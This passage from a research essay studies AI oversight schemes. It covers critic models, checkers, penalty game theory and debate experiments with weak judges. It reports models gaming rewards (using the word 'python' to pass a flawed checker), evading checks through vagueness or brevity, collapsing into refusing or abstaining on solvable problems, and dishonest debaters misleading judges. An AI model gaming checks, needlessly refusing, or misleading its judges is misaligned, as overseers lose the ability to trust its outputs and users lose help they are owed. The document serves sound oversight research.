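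Giving the second model information that the critic lacks should help. When Recchia and colleagues showed the model o3 both a correct and a flawed solution to each science question, o3 identified the first error in 79% of the flawed solutions. The best result without the correct solution was 69%. In training, a developer could let the second model see a reference solution and hide it from the critic.

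A third model could check the second, but it would need checking too, so at some point a person or a reliable tool has to test a sample. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen accusations that the second model confirmed and find that all are real, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its confirmed accusations are invented (own calculation). They would have to repeat the audit as training continues, because the critic keeps adapting to whatever the second model accepts. Experts can also be wrong. On the medical questions in FindTheFlaws, a single clinician identified the error in only 34% of the flawed answers, while the best model identified it in 80%.

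In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean offer a more reliable check. They apply fixed rules to every step of a proof, so persuasive wording cannot affect the result. But someone first has to translate the proof into Lean's formal language, and most of what people ask language models to write cannot be translated this way.

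## What do these rewards do to an honest proposer?

Rewarding a critic for verified errors encourages the proposer to be honest only if the proposer loses more points on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. It can lose points for correct answers too, because checkers and judges sometimes confirm false accusations. A conviction is an accusation by the critic that succeeds, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a share $d$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of correct answers end in conviction. If the proposer loses one point per conviction, it loses $d$ points on average for a wrong answer and $f$ for a correct one, so it gains only $d-f$ by being correct.

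With $d=0.7$ and $f=0.1$, that gap is 0.6 points. If $f$ rises to 0.4, the gap halves to 0.3, even though just as many wrong answers are convicted. This drop can make dishonesty the better strategy. Suppose a confident guess gets an extra 0.4 points from another part of the reward, for example because raters like confident answers. The proposer then scores higher by being honest when $f=0.1$, but by guessing when $f=0.4$.

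### How the gap affects training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the gap does under GRPO when the verdicts contain random errors. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{d-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the gap is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When half the answers are wrong, a gap of 0.3 reduces them about half as fast as a gap of 0.6 (own calculation). The size of the penalty doesn't appear in the formula because GRPO's normalisation removes it.

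To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

Other experiments mostly support this, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. In one experiment, a model scored 75.85% on a mathematics test after training with correct verdicts, and 72.02% when the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the gap was still 0.4.

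Real verifiers' errors also aren't random. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. On the hard problems, a correct answer has a higher expected reward than a wrong one only if the verifier rejects more than 49% of wrong answers. The gap in expected reward could therefore be large on average but negative on the questions where an honest answer is most useful.

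The gap can also disappear for one kind of wrong answer. In an arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", so $d$ was zero for those answers. The model learned to use the word, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker didn't have this flaw.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on programs with real but incomplete test suites. These suites still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones on average, so the theory predicts that faulty programs should not become more common, and they didn't. Their share drifted down as predicted in one of the three families tested, but stayed flat in the other two.

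### The cost of detail

A long answer gives the critic more to attack. Suppose the proposer writes a biography of Marie Curie with 20 claims, all true, and each has a 2% chance of a false conviction. That would happen if the critic accused 10% of correct claims and the checker wrongly confirmed a fifth of those accusations. If one conviction is enough to condemn the whole text and the errors are independent, the chance that this flawless biography is condemned is

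$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

It would be about 10% with five claims and 64% with 50, so an honest proposer can protect itself by making fewer claims.

Rewarding each claim reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Suppose the proposer earns one point per claim if the text survives and nothing if any claim is convicted. Once it has written 19 claims, a twentieth is worth adding only if its chance of conviction is below 5%, because above that the risk of losing the first 19 points outweighs the extra point. If wrong claims have a 70% chance of conviction and correct ones 2%, the proposer has to be about 96% sure of the new claim. If the rate for correct claims rises to 5%, the proposer gains nothing by adding a claim even when it is certain the claim is correct (own derivation).

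The risk compounds because of the all-or-nothing rule. If each conviction removed only the points for that claim, a fact the proposer was sure of would carry a 2% risk of losing one point, however many other claims were made. Even so, the all-or-nothing rule worked better than a proportional penalty in Li and colleagues' experiments.

A proposer can also avoid being caught in an error by being vague. "Curie won her second Nobel Prize in the early twentieth century" is true whether the date was 1911 or 1921. A proposer that doesn't know the date can safely write this sentence. So can one that does, and unless it is rewarded for precision, it has no reason to take the extra risk of writing "1911". In some of Chen and colleagues' training runs, models learned to evade checks by being vague or by saying very little.

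This doesn't always happen. In the biography experiments in *RLAC*, the proposer stated slightly more correct facts after training against an improving critic than it did before. The prompt fixed the number of sentences, which limited how far the proposer could avoid penalties by writing less.

### When declining to answer is safer

The gap determines whether a correct answer beats a wrong one, but not whether answering beats saying "I don't know". Suppose the proposer gets 1 point if its answer survives, 0 if it ends in conviction, and $a$ points for declining. If it thinks its answer has probability $p$ of being correct, it should answer when (own derivation)

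$$p>\frac{a-(1-d)}{d-f}.$$

If the reward for declining is 0.5 and every verdict is right, the threshold is 50%. With $d=0.7$ and $f=0.1$, it drops to 33%, because some wrong answers go undetected, which makes guessing more attractive. If $f$ then rises to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 67%.

Two judges with the same gap can therefore lead proposers to behave quite differently. In tests that Gupta and Joshi report, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that grades mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its gap is 0.59, almost the same as for $d=0.7$ and $f=0.1$. But when the reward for declining is 0.5, a proposer facing this grader should answer only if it is more than 82% sure. If the reward for declining is 0.65, it should never answer, because the grader accepts only 61% of correct answers (own calculation). Yue and Vance's model learned to refuse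 questions about capitals it had known, which shows how far wrongful rejections can push a model towards silence.

### Why a higher penalty for false accusations can reduce honesty

A larger penalty for false accusations would make them rarer, but it would also make correct accusations rarer, and a proposer that faces few accusations has less reason to be honest. Agarwal and colleagues model this as a game between a "solver" (the proposer) and an "auditor" (the critic). The critic decides whether to audit an answer, which here means making an accusation that triggers a check. In the basic version, the check is always right and "honest" means that the answer is correct.

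| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r_A$ | Proposer's reward if an audit finds the answer correct, or if no audit takes place |
| $r_M$ | Proposer's reward if an audit finds the answer wrong |
| $\Omega$ | Extra benefit to the proposer from a wrong but persuasive answer |
| $r_{\text{catch}}$ | Critic's reward for catching a wrong answer |
| $r_{\text{fp}}$ | Critic's penalty for accusing a correct answer |
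| $r_{\text{audit}}$ | Critic's cost for any audit, right or wrong |

A correct answer always earns $r_A$. A wrong one earns the bonus $\Omega$ but loses $r_A-r_M$ if the critic audits it. If the critic audits a share $p_{\text{audit}}$ of answers, honesty pays when

$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(r_A-r_M)>\Omega.$$

If a share $p_{\text{honest}}$ of answers is correct, an audit earns the critic on average

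$$(1-p_{\text{honest}})\,r_{\text{catch}}-p_{\text{honest}}\,r_{\text{fp}}-r_{\text{audit}}.$$

At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proposer can't always be honest in equilibrium, because the critic would then stop auditing, and dishonesty would pay. It can't always be dishonest either, because the critic would audit everything. Both must therefore mix, and each will mix only if its two options pay the same. Setting the two options equal for each side gives

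$$p_{\text{honest}}=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},\qquad p_{\text{audit}}=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}.$$

In equilibrium, how often the proposer is honest depends only on the critic's rewards, and how often the critic audits depends only on the proposer's rewards. With $r_{\text{catch}}=1$ and $r_{\text{audit}}=0.1$, honesty falls from 69% to 45% to 22.5% as the penalty for a false accusation rises from 0.3 to 1 to 3.

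This happens because a critic that risks a larger penalty will audit only if a larger share of answers is wrong. Suppose 69% of answers are correct and the penalty rises from 0.3 to 1. The critic now loses about 0.48 points per audit on average, so it audits less. Proposers then gain by giving wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers rises to 55%, where audits become worthwhile again. This equilibrium share equals the critic's threshold for making an accusation, $(r_{\text{audit}}+r_{\text{fp}})/(r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}})$. In this model, a developer who sets a high threshold to protect honest proposers therefore ends up with fewer of them.

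Punishing the proposer more severely doesn't make it more honest. If $\Omega=0.2$ and the proposer loses 1 point for a caught error, the critic audits 20% of answers. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 10% and doesn't change the proposer's honesty. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues note that in laboratory experiments with people, higher punishments reduced inspections, but offenders responded to them more than the equilibrium predicts.

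The paradox depends on the critic being free to check less. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the supervisor instead commits to an audit rate in advance. Above a certain rate, every agent reports truthfully, and just below it, every agent that can gain by lying does so. In the example, a developer who randomly audited 21% of answers, regardless of the critic's incentives, would make honesty the proposer's best choice every time. However, the audits would have to continue even when they found nothing.

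A fallible check brings back the incentive gap. If it confirms true accusations at rate $h$ and false ones at rate $e$, honesty pays when

$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(h-e)\,(r_A-r_M)>\Omega.$$

With $\Omega=0.2$, a one-point penalty for conviction and $h=0.7$, the critic has to audit 33% of answers if $e=0.1$ and 67% if $e=0.4$ (own calculation).

A worse problem arises at the higher error rate. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for a confirmed accusation, loses 0.3 for a rejected one and loses 0.1 for each audit. Auditing a correct answer then earns it $0.4-0.6\times0.3-0.1=0.12$ points on average, so it audits everything. The proposer is always honest, since honesty still earns it more, but 40% of its correct answers end in conviction (own calculation). Agarwal and colleagues identify this kind of equilibrium, in which the critic audits everything, and consider it undesirable because audits can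 be expensive.

### A critic that can tell right from wrong

The critic in the model knows how often the proposer is wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong, so it audits correct and wrong answers at the same rate. A real critic reads the answer first and may notice, for example, that a biography gives Curie's second Nobel Prize a date that doesn't fit her age.

Suppose the critic sees a warning sign that is $L$ times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a correct one. When the sign appears, the odds that the answer is wrong are $L$ times higher than before. If $t$ is the critic's threshold for making an accusation, the equilibrium share of wrong answers falls from $t$ to (own derivation)

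$$w=\frac{t}{t+L(1-t)}.$$

With equal reward and penalty and no audit cost, $t$ is 50%, so half the answers are wrong if the critic knows nothing. If $L=10$, the share of wrong answers falls to $0.5/5.5$, or about 9%. At that rate, an answer with the warning sign is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the critic has just enough reason to accuse it.

The same sign weakens the effect of the penalty in the earlier example, though it doesn't eliminate it (own calculation):

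| Penalty for a false accusation | Honesty, uninformed critic | Honesty, critic with the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 96% |
| 1 | 45% | 89% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 74% |

The sign also has to appear often enough. If $\Omega=0.2$ and a caught error loses one point, the critic must catch at least 20% of wrong answers to deter them. Suppose the sign appears on 10% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. Accusing only the answers that show it would catch just 10% of the wrong ones. The critic must also accuse some answers without the sign, and it gains from this only if enough of them are wrong. With equal reward and penalty, the equilibrium share of wrong answers is then about 52%, slightly worse than with no sign (own derivation). A critic that is excellent at spotting one rare kind of mistake therefore does almost nothing to deter wrong answers.

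A discerning critic can also make up for a poor judge. Agarwal and colleagues consider a scheme in which a judge reviews only some answers. If a wrong answer reaches the judge with probability $q_M$ and a correct one with probability $q_A$, the proposer's incentive gap is

$$q_M\,h-q_A\,e.$$

Suppose a judge convicts 70% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones. If it judges every answer, the gap between the two conviction rates is 0.3. If a critic sends it only 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, the gap widens to $0.56-0.04=0.52$. But if the critic sends 30% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones, the gap becomes $0.21-0.24=-0.03$, even though the judge is better than chance (own calculation). These figures hold only if the judge is as accurate on the selected answers as on the rest, which is doubtful when the critic has learned to pick correct answers that look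 wrong.

### Training may never reach the equilibrium

The equilibrium honesty rates show which behaviour the incentives favour, but they don't predict where training will end. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so two models that start near it won't necessarily move towards it.

If equilibrium honesty is 45% but the proposer is currently honest 80% of the time, auditing loses the critic 0.7 points per answer on average, so training makes audits rarer. Once the audit rate drops below 20%, wrong answers earn the proposer more reward on average than honest ones, and it becomes less honest. When its honesty has fallen to 30%, each audit gains the critic 0.3 points on average, so audits become common again and the proposer eventually returns to honesty. This cycle can continue indefinitely. One of the models may also get stuck, because a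 critic that has stopped making accusations no longer produces any that training could reward.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found a similar mismatch in prover–estimator games, in which one model argues for a claim and another estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In theory, the models play honestly at equilibrium. In the experiments, however, they settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

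### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues address this instability by continually adjusting the rewards. They tested this on Python programming, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both proposer and critic. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, including the three compared earlier. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a set, used it to train the proposer and then the critic, and measured the result on held-out problems. It favoured sets that had recently worked well but sometimes tried others.

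The controller measured the result with a separate score for the whole system. A correct program that the critic did not flag scored 1, a caught bug 0.5, an abstention by the proposer 0.1, a false accusation −0.3 and a missed bug −1.

Agarwal and colleagues call a faulty program a hallucination if the proposer submits it instead of abstaining. They report two headline reductions, each against a different baseline:

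| Test | Adaptive rewards | Baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 held-out problems | 28.6% | 59.8% (default rewards throughout) | 52% |
| 400 LiveCodeBench problems | 56.75% | 84.0% (rewards of 0 or 1 throughout) | 32% |

A proposer trained alone, with no reward for abstaining, had a hallucination rate of 62.2% on the held-out problems, about the same as before training.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from abstaining, not from writing better programs. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented the trained proposer from abstaining, 58% of its programs on the held-out set were faulty, only slightly below the original model's 61.9%. On LiveCodeBench, 85% were faulty, the same as for the original model.

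The proposer chose well when to abstain. When it was forced to write programs for problems it would normally have skipped, 86% failed on the held-out set and 99% on LiveCodeBench. If cut-off answers were rare, it skipped about a third of the held-out problems and withheld a correct program on about 5% (own calculation). That loss is small compared with the benefit of halving the hallucination rate. On LiveCodeBench, though, the proposer abstained so often that it ranked below the untrained model under the controller's own scoring.

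The critic's contribution is less clear. Under the default rewards, the proposer earned 0.1 either for abstaining or for submitting a faulty program that nobody caught. Once the critic stopped making accusations, as it did in the default run, the proposer lost nothing by submitting every program. Some other reward sets gave the proposer a reason to abstain even without a critic. In one, abstaining earned 0.55, so submitting a program made sense only if it had at least a 50% chance of being correct (own calculation).

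Another test supports this. Agarwal and colleagues paired proposers and critics from different stages of training and scored each pair. Two untrained models scored −0.05. Replacing only the critic with its final version raised the score to 0.09, while replacing only the proposer raised it to 0.18. Replacing both raised it to 0.21.

Rewarding abstention is also risky without a critic. In a variant of the solo run, Agarwal and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one. The proposer ended up abstaining on 97.5% of the held-out problems and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems, which kept its hallucination rate close to zero but made it useless.

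Under those rewards, the proposer should submit any program with more than a 10% chance of being correct, so this collapse wasn't a sensible response. It earned about 0.11 points per problem by abstaining almost every time, while the original model could have earned roughly 0.38 by attempting everything (own calculation). GRPO's normalisation may partly explain this. If one response in a group of eight abstains and the other seven are faulty programs, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65. A single correct program among seven faulty ones gets the same advantage, although its reward is ten times as large. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards abstaining on problems it almost never solves, and the habit could spread to problems it can solve.

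All these results come from single training runs. The comparison runs each kept one set of rewards throughout, so they don't show whether the controller's choices mattered or whether switching sets at random would have worked as well. The experiment also can't show how false convictions affect an honest proposer. Real tests decided whether the proposer's program was correct, so a false accusation lowered only the critic's reward.

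### Who pays for a rejected accusation?

When a checker rejects an accusation, the critic usually loses reward, but schemes differ in what they give the proposer. Under a zero-sum rule, the proposer gains whatever the critic loses. In Agarwal and colleagues' basic model, the proposer gets the same reward as if nobody had accused it.

A third rule suits the format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic can agree or disagree with the proposer. Elasky describes a mixed-sum reward for training the two models, meaning that their total reward isn't fixed. They win or lose reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree and are right, and both lose reward when they agree and are wrong. He and his colleagues have tested how the format affects judges' verdicts, but they didn't train models in those tests, so the rule's effect on a proposer is unknown.

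The table compares the three rules with every payment set to one point. The proposer's reward comes first in each pair.

| Outcome | Zero-sum | Proposer left whole | Mixed-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation, rejected | +1, −1 | 0, −1 | +1, −1 |
| False accusation, wrongly confirmed | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Real error, accusation confirmed | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Correct answer, no accusation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
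| Wrong answer, no accusation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

With a good critic and checker, the first two rules give the proposer nearly the same incentive. Suppose the critic accuses 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the checker is right 90% of the time. On average, a correct answer then earns the proposer 0.72 points more than a wrong one under the zero-sum rule, and 0.71 more under the rule that leaves the proposer whole. The difference is 0.92 under the mixed-sum rule, if someone discovers every wrong answer the two models agree on (own calculation).

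The difference between leaving the proposer whole and the zero-sum rule matters more when the critic is aggressive and the judge is poor. Suppose the critic accuses every answer and the judge wrongly confirms 40% of accusations against correct ones. An honest proposer that is left whole after a rejected accusation loses 0.4 points per answer on average, so it will decline to answer if declining carries no penalty. Under the zero-sum rule, it gains 0.6 points from rejected accusations and loses 0.4 from confirmed ones, a net gain of 0.2, so it keeps answering (own calculation). "Leaving the proposer whole" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the proposer gets no compensation for wrongly confirmed accusations. Even under the zero-sum rule, honest answers lose points on average once the judge confirms more than half of false accusations, and a critic can learn to raise that share.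 In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary mathematics runs, accuracy collapsed until they limited how much the critic could write.

Rewarding the proposer for rejected accusations might teach it to attract them by writing true claims that look false, such as that Marie Curie and her daughter both won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If the critic can make only one accusation, such a claim could also distract it from a real error elsewhere in the text. This is a guess about what training might produce. Ensuring that the proposer neither gains nor loses from a rejected accusation would remove the direct reward for attracting one, but not the incentive to distract the critic.

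Under the mixed-sum rule, the critic loses a point for staying silent about an error. With these rewards and a perfect judge, it should therefore disagree when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds one third, compared with one half under the other two rules. The proposer also loses a point for a wrong answer whether or not the critic objects, so its honesty no longer depends on the critic catching its errors.

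Both advantages require someone to discover the errors the two models agree on. If nobody does, neither model is penalised for agreeing on a wrong answer, and the rule becomes the zero-sum rule. If reviewers check one in ten of the answers the models agree on, the critic's threshold falls only from 50% to about 48%, unless the penalty for a shared error rises to compensate (own derivation).

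## When does a critic help a weaker judge reach the right verdict?

A judge encourages honesty only if it rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones. A critic that argues before the judge can increase the difference between these rates, even if neither has had training for the task. But adding a critic can also leave the judge's verdicts no better, or make them worse.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported their 2018 proposal for debate with experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately. Two later studies used reading comprehension, with debaters who could draw on a text that the judge couldn't see. Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories in 2023, and debate beat consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with language models as debaters, and their non-expert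 human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything. On those tasks, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The earlier gains may therefore have come largely from getting evidence to the judge.

### A critic that is free to agree

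In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The proposer wrote an answer, and the critic, the same model in a different role, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same family decided whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic, and checked the verdicts against hidden tests and answer grids.

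They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for one kind of verdict combines its precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge that approves every answer scores poorly. If 61% of the answers are correct, such a judge is right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 38 out of 100, the average of 76 for "correct" verdicts and zero for "incorrect" ones (own calculation).

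Each arrow in the table runs from consultancy to debate. The two error columns give shares of all answers judged, and the last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 99% → 98% |
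| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, mostly because their judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Accepted wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers, which understates the change because most answers were correct. For example, about 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 61% of these under consultancy and 33% after a debate, while rejecting about 5% of the correct programs in both cases. The difference between its rejection rates for wrong and correct programs therefore rose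 from about 0.35 to 0.62 (own calculation).

The gain from debate over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the large Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy and about the same in debates. The extra text and computing time don't seem to explain the gain, since adding a second consultant to defend its own answer did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's verdicts and made the smaller one's worse.

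### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and his co-authors conclude that a critic must offer the judge a usable advantage, which depends on two conditions. First, the critic has to classify answers better than the judge does unaided. Qwen3.5-122B easily met this condition as a critic, catching about 73% of the wrong programs, while its judge caught 36% alone. The gpt-oss critic caught 47%, fewer than the 60% its judge caught alone (own calculation).

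The Opus 4.6 critic helped mainly by agreeing with the proposer when the proposer was right, which a critic required to object every time couldn't have done. Opus 4.5, working alone, caught more wrong answers than the critic did, but it also rejected about 35% of the correct ones, compared with 3% for the critic (own calculation).

A further test supports the first condition. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model used as the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 from 69.2 to 80.5 under consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 83.7 in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from about 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge could find most of the critic's points without help.

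The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims. One programming task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. In the answer-only condition, the judge approved the program after retracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total was higher than the program assumed. The judge then tried a new example with three nodes and a total of 3, found that three nodes need a total of at least 5, and rejected the program.

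On another problem, however, the gpt-oss judge rejected the critic's correct warning that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

These explanations are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. The two conditions failed together in both unsuccessful pairings, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone, or whether both reflect weaker models. A version of Claude Opus produced the figures on checking by reading samples of the verdicts (or, for the puzzles, all of them), and no person has yet tested its ratings.

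Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate at least 94% of the time. For the large Qwen pairing, stopping after the first statement cut the cost per problem from about 5.9 cents to 2.1. Longer debates might still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.

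### Adding mathematics

In June 2026 the same team added three mathematics pairings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. The mathematics scores, again in macro-F1, show why that count is a little generous:

| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first statement | Full debate |
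|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Every judge did worse under consultancy than when it only read the answer, because the proposer's defence persuaded it to agree. In the gpt-oss debates, judges recovered this loss but did no better than they had without any argument. Only the large Qwen pairing gained usefully from the critic.

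The update also casts doubt on how much checking the judges do. The large Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, which would lower the judge's recall anyway. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's view without checking it, though they are told to. This is hard to reconcile with the high checking rates in their paper. One possible explanation is that a judge works through the problem but lets the critic decide what it looks for.

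One reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges that give a more even mix of verdicts. The team replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points for the three original successes, which is less than the macro-F1 gains but still clear. The same reader argued that a critic free to agree is only a "scaffolded grader", and that supervising powerful systems requires a test in which one side has a reason to mislead. The team accepts that its format isn't adversarial and wants to train models under both zero-sum and mixed-sum rewards. Its results so far show that an informed second opinion can help, but they can't show that the truth wins when a critic is determined to mislead the judge.

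### Debates about contested facts

Experiments that assign each debater a side come closer to that test, because one of them always has to defend a falsehood. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific papers could confirm or refute. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Each format produced 448 sessions, with these results:

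| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large among judges with mainstream views, but the 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Most of the harm from consultancy came from judges being persuaded to abandon correct answers. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

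How often people reach the right verdict with a consultant depends on how often the consultant defends a falsehood. People were right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it didn't. If these rates stayed the same, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was truthful about 70% of the time (own calculation). Debate therefore protects against a consultant that is often wrong, which is useful when a supervisor doesn't know how honest the consultant is, but it would lead to fewer right verdicts than consultancy when the consultant is reliable.

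Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on climate claims to see whether it worked beyond COVID-19. Only AI models judged these debates, so the results can't show whether debate helps people with strong views on the climate.

### How a few fact checks can mislead a judge

Letting the judge look up some of the disputed facts seems an obvious improvement, but one small experiment found the reverse. It used page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one side's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated, one for the correct answer and the other for a false one. The judge couldn't read the description. It could, however, ask a limited number of questions of an oracle, another copy of the model, which reported whether the description supported a particular statement.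 The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with 318 debates behind each figure:

| Questions allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, although that test covered only 39 debates.

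For the larger judge, about 60% of the new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the oracle. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made an honest debater appear dishonest. Fact-checkers make the same mistake when they treat a claim as refuted because the source doesn't mention it.

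The smaller judge more often confirmed a statement that was true but irrelevant, then sided with the dishonest debater who had made it. This error accounted for about 80% of its new mistakes. For example, someone arguing that Marie Curie won her chemistry prize in 1921 could point out that she toured the United States that year. A check would confirm the tour but would not show when she won the prize.

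A confirmed statement is weak evidence that a debater is honest, because a capable liar says mostly true things. Suppose the oracle confirms 90% of an honest debater's statements and 80% of a dishonest one's. A judge that starts undecided should be only 53% confident that a debater is honest after the oracle confirms one of their statements (own calculation). A judge that treats the confirmation as decisive will do worse than one that weighs the whole argument. More checks help if they cover the claims the answer depends on. In *RLAC*, the checker tests the disputed claim itself, so neither side can win by getting a different statement confirmed.

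### People changed their minds, and most AI judges didn't improve

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two kinds of judge directly in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike in the COVID-19 study, each person judged only one session and took no part in the debate. Judges chose a statement before and after:

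| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant, and the others could be due to chance. About 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer switched, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one (own calculation). If people had just guessed again, their accuracy would also have moved from 41% towards 50%, but they would have switched away from right and wrong answers equally often.

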